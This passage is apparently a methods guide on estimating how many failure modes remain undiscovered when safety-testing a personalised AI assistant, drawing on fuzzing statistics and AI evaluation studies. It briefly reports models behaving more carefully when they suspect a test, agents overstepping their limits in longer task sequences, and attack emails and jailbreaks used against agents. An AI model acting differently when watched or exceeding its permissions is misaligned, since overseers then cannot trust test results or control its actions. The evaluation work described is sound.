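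Here the researchers changed which items counted, instead of merging or splitting them. A safety team does the same when it decides whether a merely unhelpful reply is a failure. The KnowSum results also show how noisy such estimates can be. DeepSeek-V3's estimated total was 241 for theorems alone but 203 for a wider category that includes every theorem, although a true total cannot fall when the category grows. The same error occurred in two more of the 18 comparisons, with Gemini 1.5 Flash on theorems and a Mistral model on diseases.

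The estimated share already seen may vary less than the estimated total. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked models to describe uses for language models and merged answers whose embeddings were close. Across four merging thresholds, the share of the estimated total already seen stayed between 20% and 25% for six models. A safety team can check its own labels similarly by calculating both estimates from each person's sorting, and under one broader and one narrower sorting rule. If the estimated total ranges from 10 to 83, the failures found so far cannot give a useful estimate of it.

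### Conditions for a valid estimate

The estimates are valid only if each test is an independent draw, the method for choosing tests stays the same, and the labels are stable.

Tests are not independent when those in the same batch resemble one another. Spangher and colleagues collected their instructions in several runs. For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 when they pooled the runs, but leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. A safety team can check how much its estimate depends on any one user or batch by leaving each out in turn and recalculating.

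A suite of carefully chosen profiles is not a random sample. A covering array, for example, deliberately avoids repeating combinations of attributes, so failures that depend on particular combinations would recur less often than in a random sample of the same size. More failure modes would then appear only once, and the estimates would probably be too high. The team could run a separate set of randomly drawn profiles for the estimates.

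The results also apply only to failures that the chosen method can produce. When Spangher and colleagues replaced the small model that proposed instructions with a more advanced one, the estimate rose from 337 to 1,061. If a simulator never writes an angry user, the estimated total excludes failures that only angry users trigger. Search methods that adapt to earlier failures cause a further problem, because they change the chance of finding each mode as testing goes on.

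Reviewers revise their labels as they learn from the failures they read. A team might start with one failure mode for "ignores health facts" and later split it into several. It then has to relabel the earlier failures by the new rule, or some modes that look new will be old ones under new names.

The Good-Turing estimate also requires the team to fix the sample size in advance. A team that recalculates the estimate after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies these ideas to AI failures labelled by a language model and develops an estimate that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

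### The test on six programs

Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, including the encryption library openssl and the video library ffmpeg. A fuzzer ran ten times on each program, for 100 hours each time, or 6,000 hours in total. Böhme treated paths through the code as the species because errors were too rare to count.

The table compares the total number of paths that Chao1 predicted after six hours with the number the fuzzer had found after 100 hours. Böhme reports the estimated share of paths found, so each predicted total is the number of paths found divided by that share. The totals are approximate because both the number and the share are averages over ten runs.

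| Program | Paths found in 6 hours | Predicted total | Paths found in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,650 | 2,665 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,340 | 2,623 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 1,210 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 |
| wireshark | 427 | 440 | 456 |

Within 100 hours, the fuzzer had found more paths than predicted in four of the six programs. It also passed the prediction for libxml2 in a longer run, which reached about 10,800 paths after 800 hours. These results are expected because Chao1 estimates a lower bound. But the prediction for ffmpeg was almost a third too high, so Chao1 can also overshoot early in testing. This happens partly because the fuzzer adapts its search as it learns, which violates the requirement for a fixed sampling method.

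Böhme also tested how quickly the estimated totals became accurate, using the same formula's estimates at 100 hours in place of the true totals, which were unknown. The estimates came within 10% of those figures by 12 hours for four programs and by 48 hours for the other two. The error was bound to shrink as testing approached 100 hours, so this is weaker evidence than the 800-hour run, which compares a prediction with paths that the fuzzer later found.

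The estimated discovery probability stayed within a factor of ten across ten runs on the same program, while it varied by a factor of 1,000 or more between programs. This shows that one run is a reasonable guide to another of the same length, but not that the estimate is correct.

It is unclear how far these results apply to an assistant. The fuzzer ran tens of millions of inputs in its first 12 hours on the image library, and software can identify a path without error. A safety team may have only 60 failures, sorted by people who disagree about which ones are distinct.

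### How far ahead the curve can go

A team can also estimate how many new failure modes another round of testing would reveal. Böhme gives a formula for extending the discovery curve by *m* more tests:

expected modes = *S* + *f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁ ÷ (*nf*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*],

where *n* is now the number of conversations and *f*₀ is the estimated number of unseen modes, six in the example. Another 500 conversations should reveal about 1.3 new modes, and another 2,000 about 3.8. With profiles as the unit, *n* is 50, *Q*₁ replaces *f*₁ and the number of unseen modes is 16. Fifty new users with 40 conversations each should then reveal about six new modes. That is the better forecast for a team that plans to add users.

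The Chao1 estimate of six unseen modes covers all those still unseen, not just those expected in the next round. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives an example in which researchers asked a language model the same question 15 times. Chao's formula estimated the total number of meanings still unseen, which was higher than the number of new meanings expected in the next batch of answers.

Ecologists usually extend a curve only to twice the original sample, which here means 2,000 more conversations. Beyond that, the forecast depends increasingly on the estimate of *f*₀. In the example, the forecast levels off at 20 modes because the formula takes 20 as the total. Since 20 is a lower bound, long forecasts will tend to be too low. Böhme cites a proof that forecasting is possible up to about log *n* times the original sample, or 7.6 times for 2,000 conversations. However, that result concerns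 the best that any method can guarantee, and small samples still give large errors.

Even a short forecast can be badly wrong. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, Böhme's formula predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. The real figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had suddenly reached a new part of the program. A chatbot team's forecast could be wrong for a similar reason if its simulated users start to mention a subject that had never come up before.

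A team can test its forecasts on the data it already has. Li and colleagues shuffled their answers 100 times and used a half, a third or a quarter of them to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions closely matched the real counts. This supports forecasts for up to three times as many new answers as the original sample, but their published totals assume 100 times as many. A safety team could draw 25 of its 50 users at random, predict how many new modes the other 25 will reveal, and repeat this with different halves. This would test whether the formula suits the data, but not whether next month's users will resemble this month's, because shuffling makes the two halves alike.

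## Working out why new failures have stopped appearing

A flat discovery curve, known as *saturation*, sometimes shows only that the testers' method has stopped finding new failure modes, though testers often take it as a sign that few remain. In *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing*, the software-testing researchers Groce and Regehr describe a pattern they have seen many times. A fuzzer finds many bugs in a program, then fewer, then almost none, and then a different fuzzer finds many more in the same program.

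A flat curve has at least seven possible explanations, and several may apply at once:

| Explanation | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Few failure modes remain | Every known mode has turned up many times | The other tests in this table find little |
| The remaining modes are rare | Every known mode has turned up many times | Run far more conversations, or aim tests at rare situations |
| The generator repeats itself | New conversations closely resemble old ones | Run a second, independent generator |
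| The taxonomy has no place for new modes | Failures keep coming, but all go under old labels | Have someone sort the failures without seeing the list |
| The judge cannot see them | Users complain about the kind of reply that passes | Re-judge a sample of passes |
| Each prompt ran too few times | The same conversation fails on one run and passes on the next | Repeat conversations that passed |
| The model suspects a test | Real conversations fail in ways that simulated ones don't | Change only the signs that a conversation is a test |

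Counting how often each known failure mode turned up won't show the team whether its search is almost complete or has missed only rare failures, because both cases typically produce the same pattern of counts.

### Failures too rare for the suite

Suppose, as an illustration, that an assistant has 30 failure modes. Ten of them each occur in 1 of every 200 conversations, and the other twenty each occur in 1 of every 100,000. If the team runs independent conversations, it should find these numbers of modes on average:

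| Conversations | Common modes found (of 10) | Rare modes found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| 20,000 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| 200,000 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

After 2,000 conversations, the curve is flat at ten. The chance that no rare mode has appeared is e^−0.4, or about 67%. If none has, the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates of what remains are both zero, because each common mode has appeared about ten times and none has appeared only once. If a single rare failure appears, the Chao1 estimate of the total is 11.

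At a million conversations a day, each of the twenty rare modes would cause about ten failures a day, or 200 in total. The common modes would cause 50,000 a day, so the developer might not notice the rare ones until after fixing the common ones.

A failure mode can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare, or because the situation is common but the assistant seldom mishandles it. One assistant might always mishandle a drug interaction that comes up once in 100,000 conversations. Another might get headache questions in 1% of its conversations and mishandle 1 in 1,000 of them. Both failures have the same overall rate. Repeating headache questions would eventually expose the second failure, but the team needs a test user who takes the interacting drugs to find the first.

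In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures before release. For each query, they estimate the chance *p* that a single reply shows a particular unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest *p* in a set rises with the number of queries, and that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies its −log *p* by about the same factor. Suppose the highest *p* is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Another drop of a quarter, to 2.25, gives a forecast of about 0.6% for 10,000 queries, and one more gives about 2% for 100,000.

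When Jones and colleagues used 900 to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones. It also needs a named behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so it can't predict how many unknown failure modes remain.

### The rising cost of each discovery

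Finding new failures usually takes more effort as testing goes on. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines can halve the time a fuzzer takes to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug within the same time limit may require doubling the number again.

This could happen if a program has bugs at every level of rarity. If one bug appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs, another in 1 of 2,000, another in 1 of 4,000 and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs reveals about one more bug. Böhme and Falk simulated adding machines by rescaling their recorded times as if the fuzzer had run faster. They ignored the extra computation needed to coordinate the machines, so a real test would need more computation than they estimated. Their direct evidence on known vulnerabilities comes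 from only 25 programs, and much of their other evidence concerns newly reached code.

A curve can also look flat only because of the time scale it is plotted on. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. On an ordinary time scale, the amount of code reached always seemed to level off. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by ten, 31 of the 32 programs showed no sign of a limit. The researchers also tested seven statistical estimators of total reachable code, including Chao2. All seven predicted maximums that the fuzzers could go on to exceed.

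The running example, with 14 failure modes in 2,000 conversations, shows the same effect. Each further batch of 500 conversations adds fewer modes than the last, but each doubling of the suite adds more, with 2.4 new modes from 250 to 500 conversations, 3.1 from 500 to 1,000 and 3.9 from 1,000 to 2,000. If each later doubling added about four modes, finding the next four would take 2,000 more conversations, and finding the four after that would take another 4,000.

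A logarithmic scale would not reveal the twenty rare modes in the earlier illustration. Doubling that suite from 1,000 to 2,000 conversations finds only 0.3 more modes on average, because every failure mode in the illustration is either common or very rare.

### Searches that adapt to what they find

The Good-Turing and Chao estimates are unreliable when a search uses its earlier finds to choose what to try next. A greybox fuzzer, for example, keeps inputs that reach new code and makes small changes to them, so an error may become easier to find as the search continues. Statisticians call the resulting distortion *adaptive bias*.

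Pooling conversations from before and after a change in the search can make the remaining risk look too low. Suppose a search runs 2,000 conversations, and after the first 1,500 it starts generating variations of one about a user who has stopped taking a drug. The last 500 conversations reveal five new failure modes, once each, and no other mode has turned up only once. For the whole search, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation reveals a new failure mode is 5 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25%, but the discovery rate over the last 500 conversations is 5 ÷ 500 = 1%.

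The search can also make a rare failure mode look common. If it finds a mode once and then generates 30 variants that all fail, that mode no longer counts as seen only once. The estimate falls, even though the team has learned nothing about the modes it has not found.

Böhme found that adaptive bias was largest early in a fuzzing run and shrank as discoveries slowed. Even so, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that an engineer who stops when the usual estimates fall below an acceptable risk might need to test for orders of magnitude longer. They developed new estimators to account for the bias, but a search that writes conversations may adapt differently from a fuzzer.

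Ecologists face a similar problem when they search more thoroughly around each animal they find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to their solution, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each find by 1 divided by the chance that the survey would include it. A chatbot team will rarely know that chance. The paper also suggests comparing predictions with actual discoveries during the search. If the team predicts one new failure mode in the next 500 conversations and finds six, it should also distrust its estimate of the total.

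A simpler safeguard, as with covering arrays, is to calculate the estimates from a separate random sample, say 500 of the 2,000 conversations, and use the adaptive search only to find failures.

### Generators that run out of ideas

A generator can repeat itself even when its designers reward it for novelty. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to write prompts that provoke unsafe replies. An earlier method rewarded each prompt for having a low average similarity to all previous ones. As prompts accumulate, one more barely changes that average, so the generator can keep repeating an unusual prompt and still be rewarded.

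Suppose a prompt has an average cosine similarity of 0.20 to 10,000 earlier prompts. After the generator has repeated it 100 times, its average similarity to the enlarged history is still only

(10,000 × 0.20 + 100 × 1) ÷ 10,100 ≈ 0.21.

Zhao and colleagues compare each prompt only with its nearest neighbours, which exposes the repetition quickly. A safety team can similarly check whether the typical distance from a new conversation to its nearest earlier one keeps shrinking. If it does, the generator is probably producing less new material. The team should also compare the facts in the conversations, because an embedding may not capture the one fact that changes the safe reply.

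Some failures lie outside what a generator can produce, however long it runs. Groce and Regehr give the example of Csmith, a program that writes test code for compilers. It cannot write code that compares strings, so it will never find a bug in how a compiler handles string comparisons. Similarly, a user simulator might always call medicines by their correct names, while real users write "the little pink pill". Persona collapse, in which simulated users behave alike, also limits which failures a test can find.

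When new failures stop appearing, changing how the tests are generated can uncover more even if extra computing time does not. When Groce and Regehr tested a compiler for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), they found a few bugs right away and then nothing new for several days. They added new ways to alter the test programs, and more bugs appeared. During the next long lull, they found only a few bugs in more than a billion compilations. They then started from a wider set of example programs and found several new bugs, some in a component their earlier tests had never reached.

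*ProbeLLM* tests language models by alternating between questions on new subjects and variations on earlier questions. The table compares the clusters of failures it found with those from existing benchmarks. The number of failures in each column is the number of clusters multiplied by their average size.

| Model | Clusters, existing benchmarks | Failures in those clusters | Clusters, *ProbeLLM* | Failures in those clusters |
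|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |

For three of the four models, *ProbeLLM* found more clusters from fewer failures, so the extra clusters didn't come from having more failures. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them again, few clusters contained failures from both. Part of this separation may come from style, since a model wrote the new questions and the method groups failures by embeddings. These questions also had answers that a program or a web search could check, unlike most personal advice.

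The level at which a curve flattens also depends on the generator. SafeAudit's uncovered rate is the share of new cases that a benchmark's safety rules fail to stop. It levelled off as the researchers added cases, so more cases from the same generator would barely change it, even where most of them remained unsafe. But the rate varied widely between environments and was much lower when a simpler generator wrote the cases.

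### New failures that the labels or the judge hide

If the test keeps finding failures but no new modes, the taxonomy may be too broad. For example, a label such as "ignores a health fact" that has grown from 5 failures to 60 may cover several modes. To check, the team could ask someone who has not seen the taxonomy to sort the latest 50 failures by cause.

Groce and Regehr point out that coverage and bug discovery can level off separately. If a suite has covered every entry on its list but still finds new failures, the list is too coarse to guide further testing. If coverage keeps rising but no new failures appear, the tests may be adding variety that has little to do with risk. A test generator for a personalised assistant could do this by continually inventing new hobbies for its users.

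A judge's mistakes matter most when they are systematic. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared its automatic judge with a human on 200 replies. The judge caught 76% of the replies the human labelled as failures. If the 24% it missed were random, it would still almost certainly catch a failure mode that occurred ten times, because the chance of missing all ten is 0.24^10, less than one in a million. But a judge that isn't given the user's profile could miss every dangerous recommendation of ibuprofen, however many times the assistant makes it.

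### Prompts that fail only occasionally

A prompt that causes a failure 10% of the time will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. To measure how much such short tests miss, Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, on two small open models. They ran each prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate test.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
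| Unsafe replies, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed many of the prompts that could cause a failure. For Qwen, 790 (16%) of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five runs failed at least once in the longer test.

Some of those failures may be errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 safe replies, 14% of prompts that produce only safe replies would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. A person should therefore read any failure that appears only once. More failing prompts also do not necessarily mean more failure modes, since hundreds of prompts could expose the same weakness.

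Repeating every prompt 150 times would take a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which passing prompts were most likely to fail later. The 10% it ranked highest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures did almost as well for Qwen. But either approach could be poor at finding new failure modes, because prompts that resemble known failures may well fail in the same way. The team should also repeat some randomly chosen passing prompts.

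Test settings can also affect whether failures appear. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores in a short test could have substantially different failure rates when the same prompts ran many times. The short test used three runs at a temperature of zero, which makes replies as predictable as possible, while the longer test also used higher temperatures. The failures counted included gibberish, so the models may not have differed in how often they gave dangerous advice. Still, a team should repeat its tests at the temperature that real users will get.

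When retesting an assistant with memory, the team should repeat the memory search as well as the reply. If it reuses the saved notes and regenerates only the last message, it cannot find failures that happen when the search occasionally misses a note, such as one about a blood thinner.

### A model that suspects a test

A model may behave more carefully when a conversation looks like a test. If so, every simulated conversation could pass while real ones fail. The risk probably varies with the subject, because a question about a headache looks less like a test than a scenario designed to elicit misconduct does.

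To check whether failures have stopped because the model recognises tests, a team could run the same conversations in two versions that differ only in how artificial they look. One version might have placeholder names, perfect spelling and a risky fact placed just before the question, while the other would give the same facts in a real user's words. If the realistic version fails more often over many runs, the model may be responding to signs of a test, though the tidier text may also be easier to interpret. Adding a sentence that calls the conversation a test helps to separate these explanations. If that sentence alone lowers the failure rate, the model's behaviour depends on whether it treats the conversation as a test.

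Searching the model's reasoning text for remarks about tests takes less work but is less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a model that does not mention a test may still be treating the conversation as a possible test.

### Checking a flat curve

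Suppose a team's curve has flattened at ten failure modes after 2,000 conversations, 100 of which failed. (All the results in this example are invented.) The team first runs another 2,000 conversations from a second generator. This generator should use a different model, different instructions and, ideally, a list of situations written by different people. Someone who doesn't know which generator produced each failure then sorts all the failures into modes, using the same rule throughout.

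The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total. If the generators find *n*₁ and *n*₂ modes, and *m* of these are the same, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Ecologists use this formula when they mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch. If the first generator found 10 failure modes and the second finds 11, of which eight are already known, the estimated total is 10 × 11 ÷ 8, or about 14, of which the team has found 13. If only three are already known, the estimate is about 37.

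The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every mode is equally easy to find. Common failures tend to appear in both searches, which makes the estimate too low. In the illustration with twenty rare modes, both generators would probably find the same ten common modes, and the formula would give a total of ten. Specialised testers tend to find different failures, which makes the estimate too high. The 12% overlap between personas in *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* shows the value of using several kinds of tester, but using it in the formula would exaggerate the number of bugs left.

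Next, the team plants failures in a copy of the assistant. For example, the team could stop the memory search from returning notes about blood thinners, or make the assistant give unsafe advice only after 50 messages. The people running the tests should not know what has changed. If they miss a planted failure, the team checks whether any conversation triggered it. If one did, the judge missed the failure; otherwise, the generator never created the situation needed to trigger it.

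The software study included a test of this kind, with 20 planted bugs. A single AI tester missed five and a committee of three missed two. With so few bugs, the 95% range for the share found is wide, roughly 51% to 91% for the single tester and 68% to 99% for the committee. Planted failures should also vary in difficulty. If all of them are easy to trigger, finding every one is weak evidence that the testing would catch failures that appear only when four particular facts coincide.

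A person who can see the full profile and history then re-judges 200 of the 1,900 conversations that passed. Three are failures, and one of these belongs to a new mode. At that rate, about 29 of all the passes would be missed failures, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 82. The team could also re-judge a separate group of conversations in which a stored fact should have changed the reply, since a random sample may contain few of them.

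Next, the team takes 200 conversations that passed and either adds 50 harmless messages before the final request or moves the important disclosure several sessions earlier. Each original should run as many times as its longer version, so that extra chances to fail don't look like an effect of length. Suppose the total is now 16 failure modes: ten from the original suite, three from the second generator, one from the re-judged passes and two from the longer histories.

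Finally, the team redraws the curve with one line for each source and one for all sources combined. If the original generator's line is still flat but the line for long histories is climbing, the next tests should use long histories.

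## Deciding that enough has been tested and reporting it

Before running the first conversation, a team should decide how much testing will count as enough. If it decided afterwards, it could make almost any suite look adequate by merging attribute values, loosening a distance threshold or sorting failures into broader groups. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that developers publish in advance the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria.

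### A stopping rule with four conditions

A rule for the running example might require the suite to meet all four of these conditions. The levels are illustrative.

| Condition | Level | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Listed scenarios | Each of the 76 entries on the list matters to the request in at least 29 conversations | Gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 10% of them |
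| High-risk combinations | The profiles include every triple of values for age, health condition, medication and alcohol use | Any of these facts can make ordinary advice about medicines dangerous |
| Discovery probability | At most 0.1% per conversation | At a million conversations a day, about 1,000 would show an unseen failure mode, if real use resembled the tests |
| Second search | The first search already found at least 80% of the failure modes that an independent generator finds | A lower share suggests that the first generator missed a lot |

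Writing the rule first can show that a plan won't work. The four high-risk attributes have 256 triples, and covering them all takes at least 64 profiles, so the 50 profiles in the running example can't meet the second condition however well the team chooses them.

The team should calculate the discovery probability only once, at a planned point. The rule should also list failures, such as advice that could kill someone, that block a release whatever the four figures are. If the budget runs out before the suite meets every condition, the team should report which conditions it did not meet.

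Some groups of users need less testing than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool that stops testing each group once the uncertainty range around that group's score is narrower than a width the tester has chosen. In nine trials of about 2,000 tests each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the tests and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

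When a score is below 1%, optstop treats the range as five times wider, so that it doesn't stop before a rare event has had a chance to occur. A safety team should therefore score failures as 1 and safe replies as 0. If the team scores safe replies as 1 instead, an assistant that is safe 99.5% of the time scores 99.5%, and optstop doesn't widen the range. In a simplified calculation with a 97% range and a maximum width of 0.05, a group with no failures needs about 80 conversations without the widening and about 420 with it.

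### How much a clean result proves

A test with no failures is weak evidence if the failures in question are rare. Kaur uses the term *false certification* for a clean result from a model that does cause harm. If the model causes harm in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance of a clean result from *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a harm rate of 1%, a test of 299 prompts has just under a 5% chance of a clean result. At 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, has a 59% chance, and getting below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

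Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between a higher harm rate, *p*, and half that rate. The odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* ÷ 2)]^*n*.

For someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely, 520 clean prompts have these effects:

| Rates compared | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
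| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The first row is substantial evidence, and Kaur uses such results to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The other two rows barely change the starting figure of 50%.

The amount of evidence a team needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a clean result to multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.01 or less. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

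Covering many kinds of user does not remove this limit, because the formulas depend only on the harm rate and the number of trials. Even if each of 520 conversations has a different user, a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations has a 59% chance of never appearing. Spreading a fixed number of tests over more users also leaves less evidence about each one. If all 2,000 conversations in the running example had been independent and without a failure, the team could say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate was below 0.15%. For any one of the 50 users, with only 40 conversations, they could say only that the user's failure rate was below 7.2%.

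More users do help when conversations with the same user tend to turn out alike. Kaur uses a standard correction for such clusters:

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 40 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 conversations are worth about 408 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends calculating the upper limit with a model that lets the failure rate vary between users. One such model, the beta-binomial, raises the limit in the running example from 0.15% to about 0.4%.

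What counts as one trial can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of its always-on agents, called dots. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, their success rate is below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. If all the attacks in a run succeed or fail together, there were only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 3%.

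Aiming tests better can provide more evidence without adding more tests. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would expose harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds no harm, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign that exposes harm in 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence, because a clean result is equally unlikely for either kind. A safety team can use planted failures to estimate how often a campaign exposes harm in unsafe models, but the rate for acceptable models is harder to measure.

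### A coverage report for the running example

This one-page report uses the earlier figures where they exist and invents the rest.

The suite tested one version of the assistant, with its normal memory settings. It has 2,000 simulated conversations, 40 with each of 50 randomly drawn users, none of whom had used the assistant before.

The judge was a model that could see the full user profile and conversation history. A person re-judged 200 of the 1,940 passes and found one failure that the model had missed, which belonged to a known failure mode.

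**Failures:** 60 of 2,000 conversations (3%), in 14 failure modes.

| Measure | Result | Target | Denominator and counting rule | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed scenarios | 51 of 76 (67%) | 76 | 40 profile values, 24 history values, eight kinds of harm and four values for whom the advice concerns; each must matter to the request in at least 29 conversations | 16 entries never appear, 13 of them history values |
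| High-risk triples | 139 of 256 (54%) | 256 | Triples of values for age, health condition, medication and alcohol use; one profile must have all three | 117 triples untried; the facts need not matter to the request |
| Discovery probability | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | 0.1% | Modes seen once, divided by conversations; failures that the same fix prevents are one mode | Eight modes occurred with only one user each, so more users would probably reveal more |
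| Second search | 9 of 11 (82%) | 80% | Modes found by the second generator that the first had also found | Both generators write only in English |
| Self-harm | No failures in 250 | None set | Conversations about self-harm, five per user | The true rate could be 1.4%, allowing for a correlation of 0.1 within each user's conversations |

**Decision:** continue testing, because the suite meets only one of the four conditions.

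The table also shows what to test next. Each profile contains four of the high-risk triples, so covering the 117 missing ones will take at least 30 more profiles. Some of the new profiles should include earlier sessions, which would begin to fill the largest gap in the list.

The report supports some sentences that a developer might want to publish, but not others that sound similar:

| Supported | Not supported |
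|---|---|
| "In simulated first sessions with 50 users, the assistant failed in 3% of conversations." | "The assistant fails 3% of the time." Real users may ask different questions and have long histories. |
| "The profiles include 54% of the triples of four high-risk attributes." | "We tested 54% of high-risk users." A triple leaves out everything else about the person. |
| "We saw no failures in 250 simulated conversations about self-harm." | "The assistant is safe for people at risk of self-harm." |
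| "A second generator found two failure modes that the first had missed." | "Two independent searches found nearly all the failure modes." Both could have missed the same ones. |

Averaging the measures would hide most of this. If the team treats 99.7% as the score for discovery probability, the four results average 76%. Covering all the high-risk triples would raise that to 87% if nothing else changed, even though the suite would still contain no returning users. The 99.7% also inflates the average, because a suite would score 98% for discovery probability even if one conversation in 50 was expected to reveal a new failure mode. Kaur notes that no method of combining results can add evidence that the tests did not provide.

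### When to measure again

A new model makes the old failure counts outdated, even if the developer expects it to be safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's disclosure that these models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and that it then adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so a low failure rate may be weaker evidence of safety for the newer model. The team can reuse its profiles and requests, but it must recalculate the discovery probability and repeat the second search.

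If the memory system changes, the team also has to recheck which history features the suite covers, because the same earlier conversations may now supply different memories. Longer-running use also warrants its own tests, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI gave its dots an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed the limits on what they could do along the way. Going from five related tasks to ten raised the share of samples flagged for moderate overstepping from 8.6% to 19.7%, so testing only the shorter sequence would have underestimated the problem by about half. None of the violations was severe.

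A new group of users changes the list of high-risk triples. If the developer in the running example opens the assistant to teenagers and adds an age band for them, the list grows from 256 to 304 triples, and coverage falls from 54% to 46% even though the assistant has not changed.

If a small update introduces a problem that occurs in 1% of conversations, testing 299 new independent conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that an update made the assistant safer takes far more testing. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

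### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers several dimensions that matter for a personalised assistant. It includes six categories of tests for users under 18 and long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also includes cases in which a user's intent becomes clear only from the whole conversation, which OpenAI ran with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

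The card's sections on safety, health, alignment and dots do not state what share of user profiles or histories the tests covered. The description of the simulated mental-health conversations also omits how many kinds of user they included and how long the conversations ran. OpenAI says it made these tests deliberately difficult, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The score for those conversations is the share of the assistant's replies that comply with policy. If each conversation contained 50 replies, one of them unsafe, the score would be 98% even though every conversation included a failure. A reader would also need the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

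OpenAI is more explicit about the limits of its clean results. Six days after publishing the card, it added a caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In one of those tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked neither of the two decoy services OpenAI had planted near a difficult hacking task. The card describes this as limited evidence about the model's behavior on other tasks.

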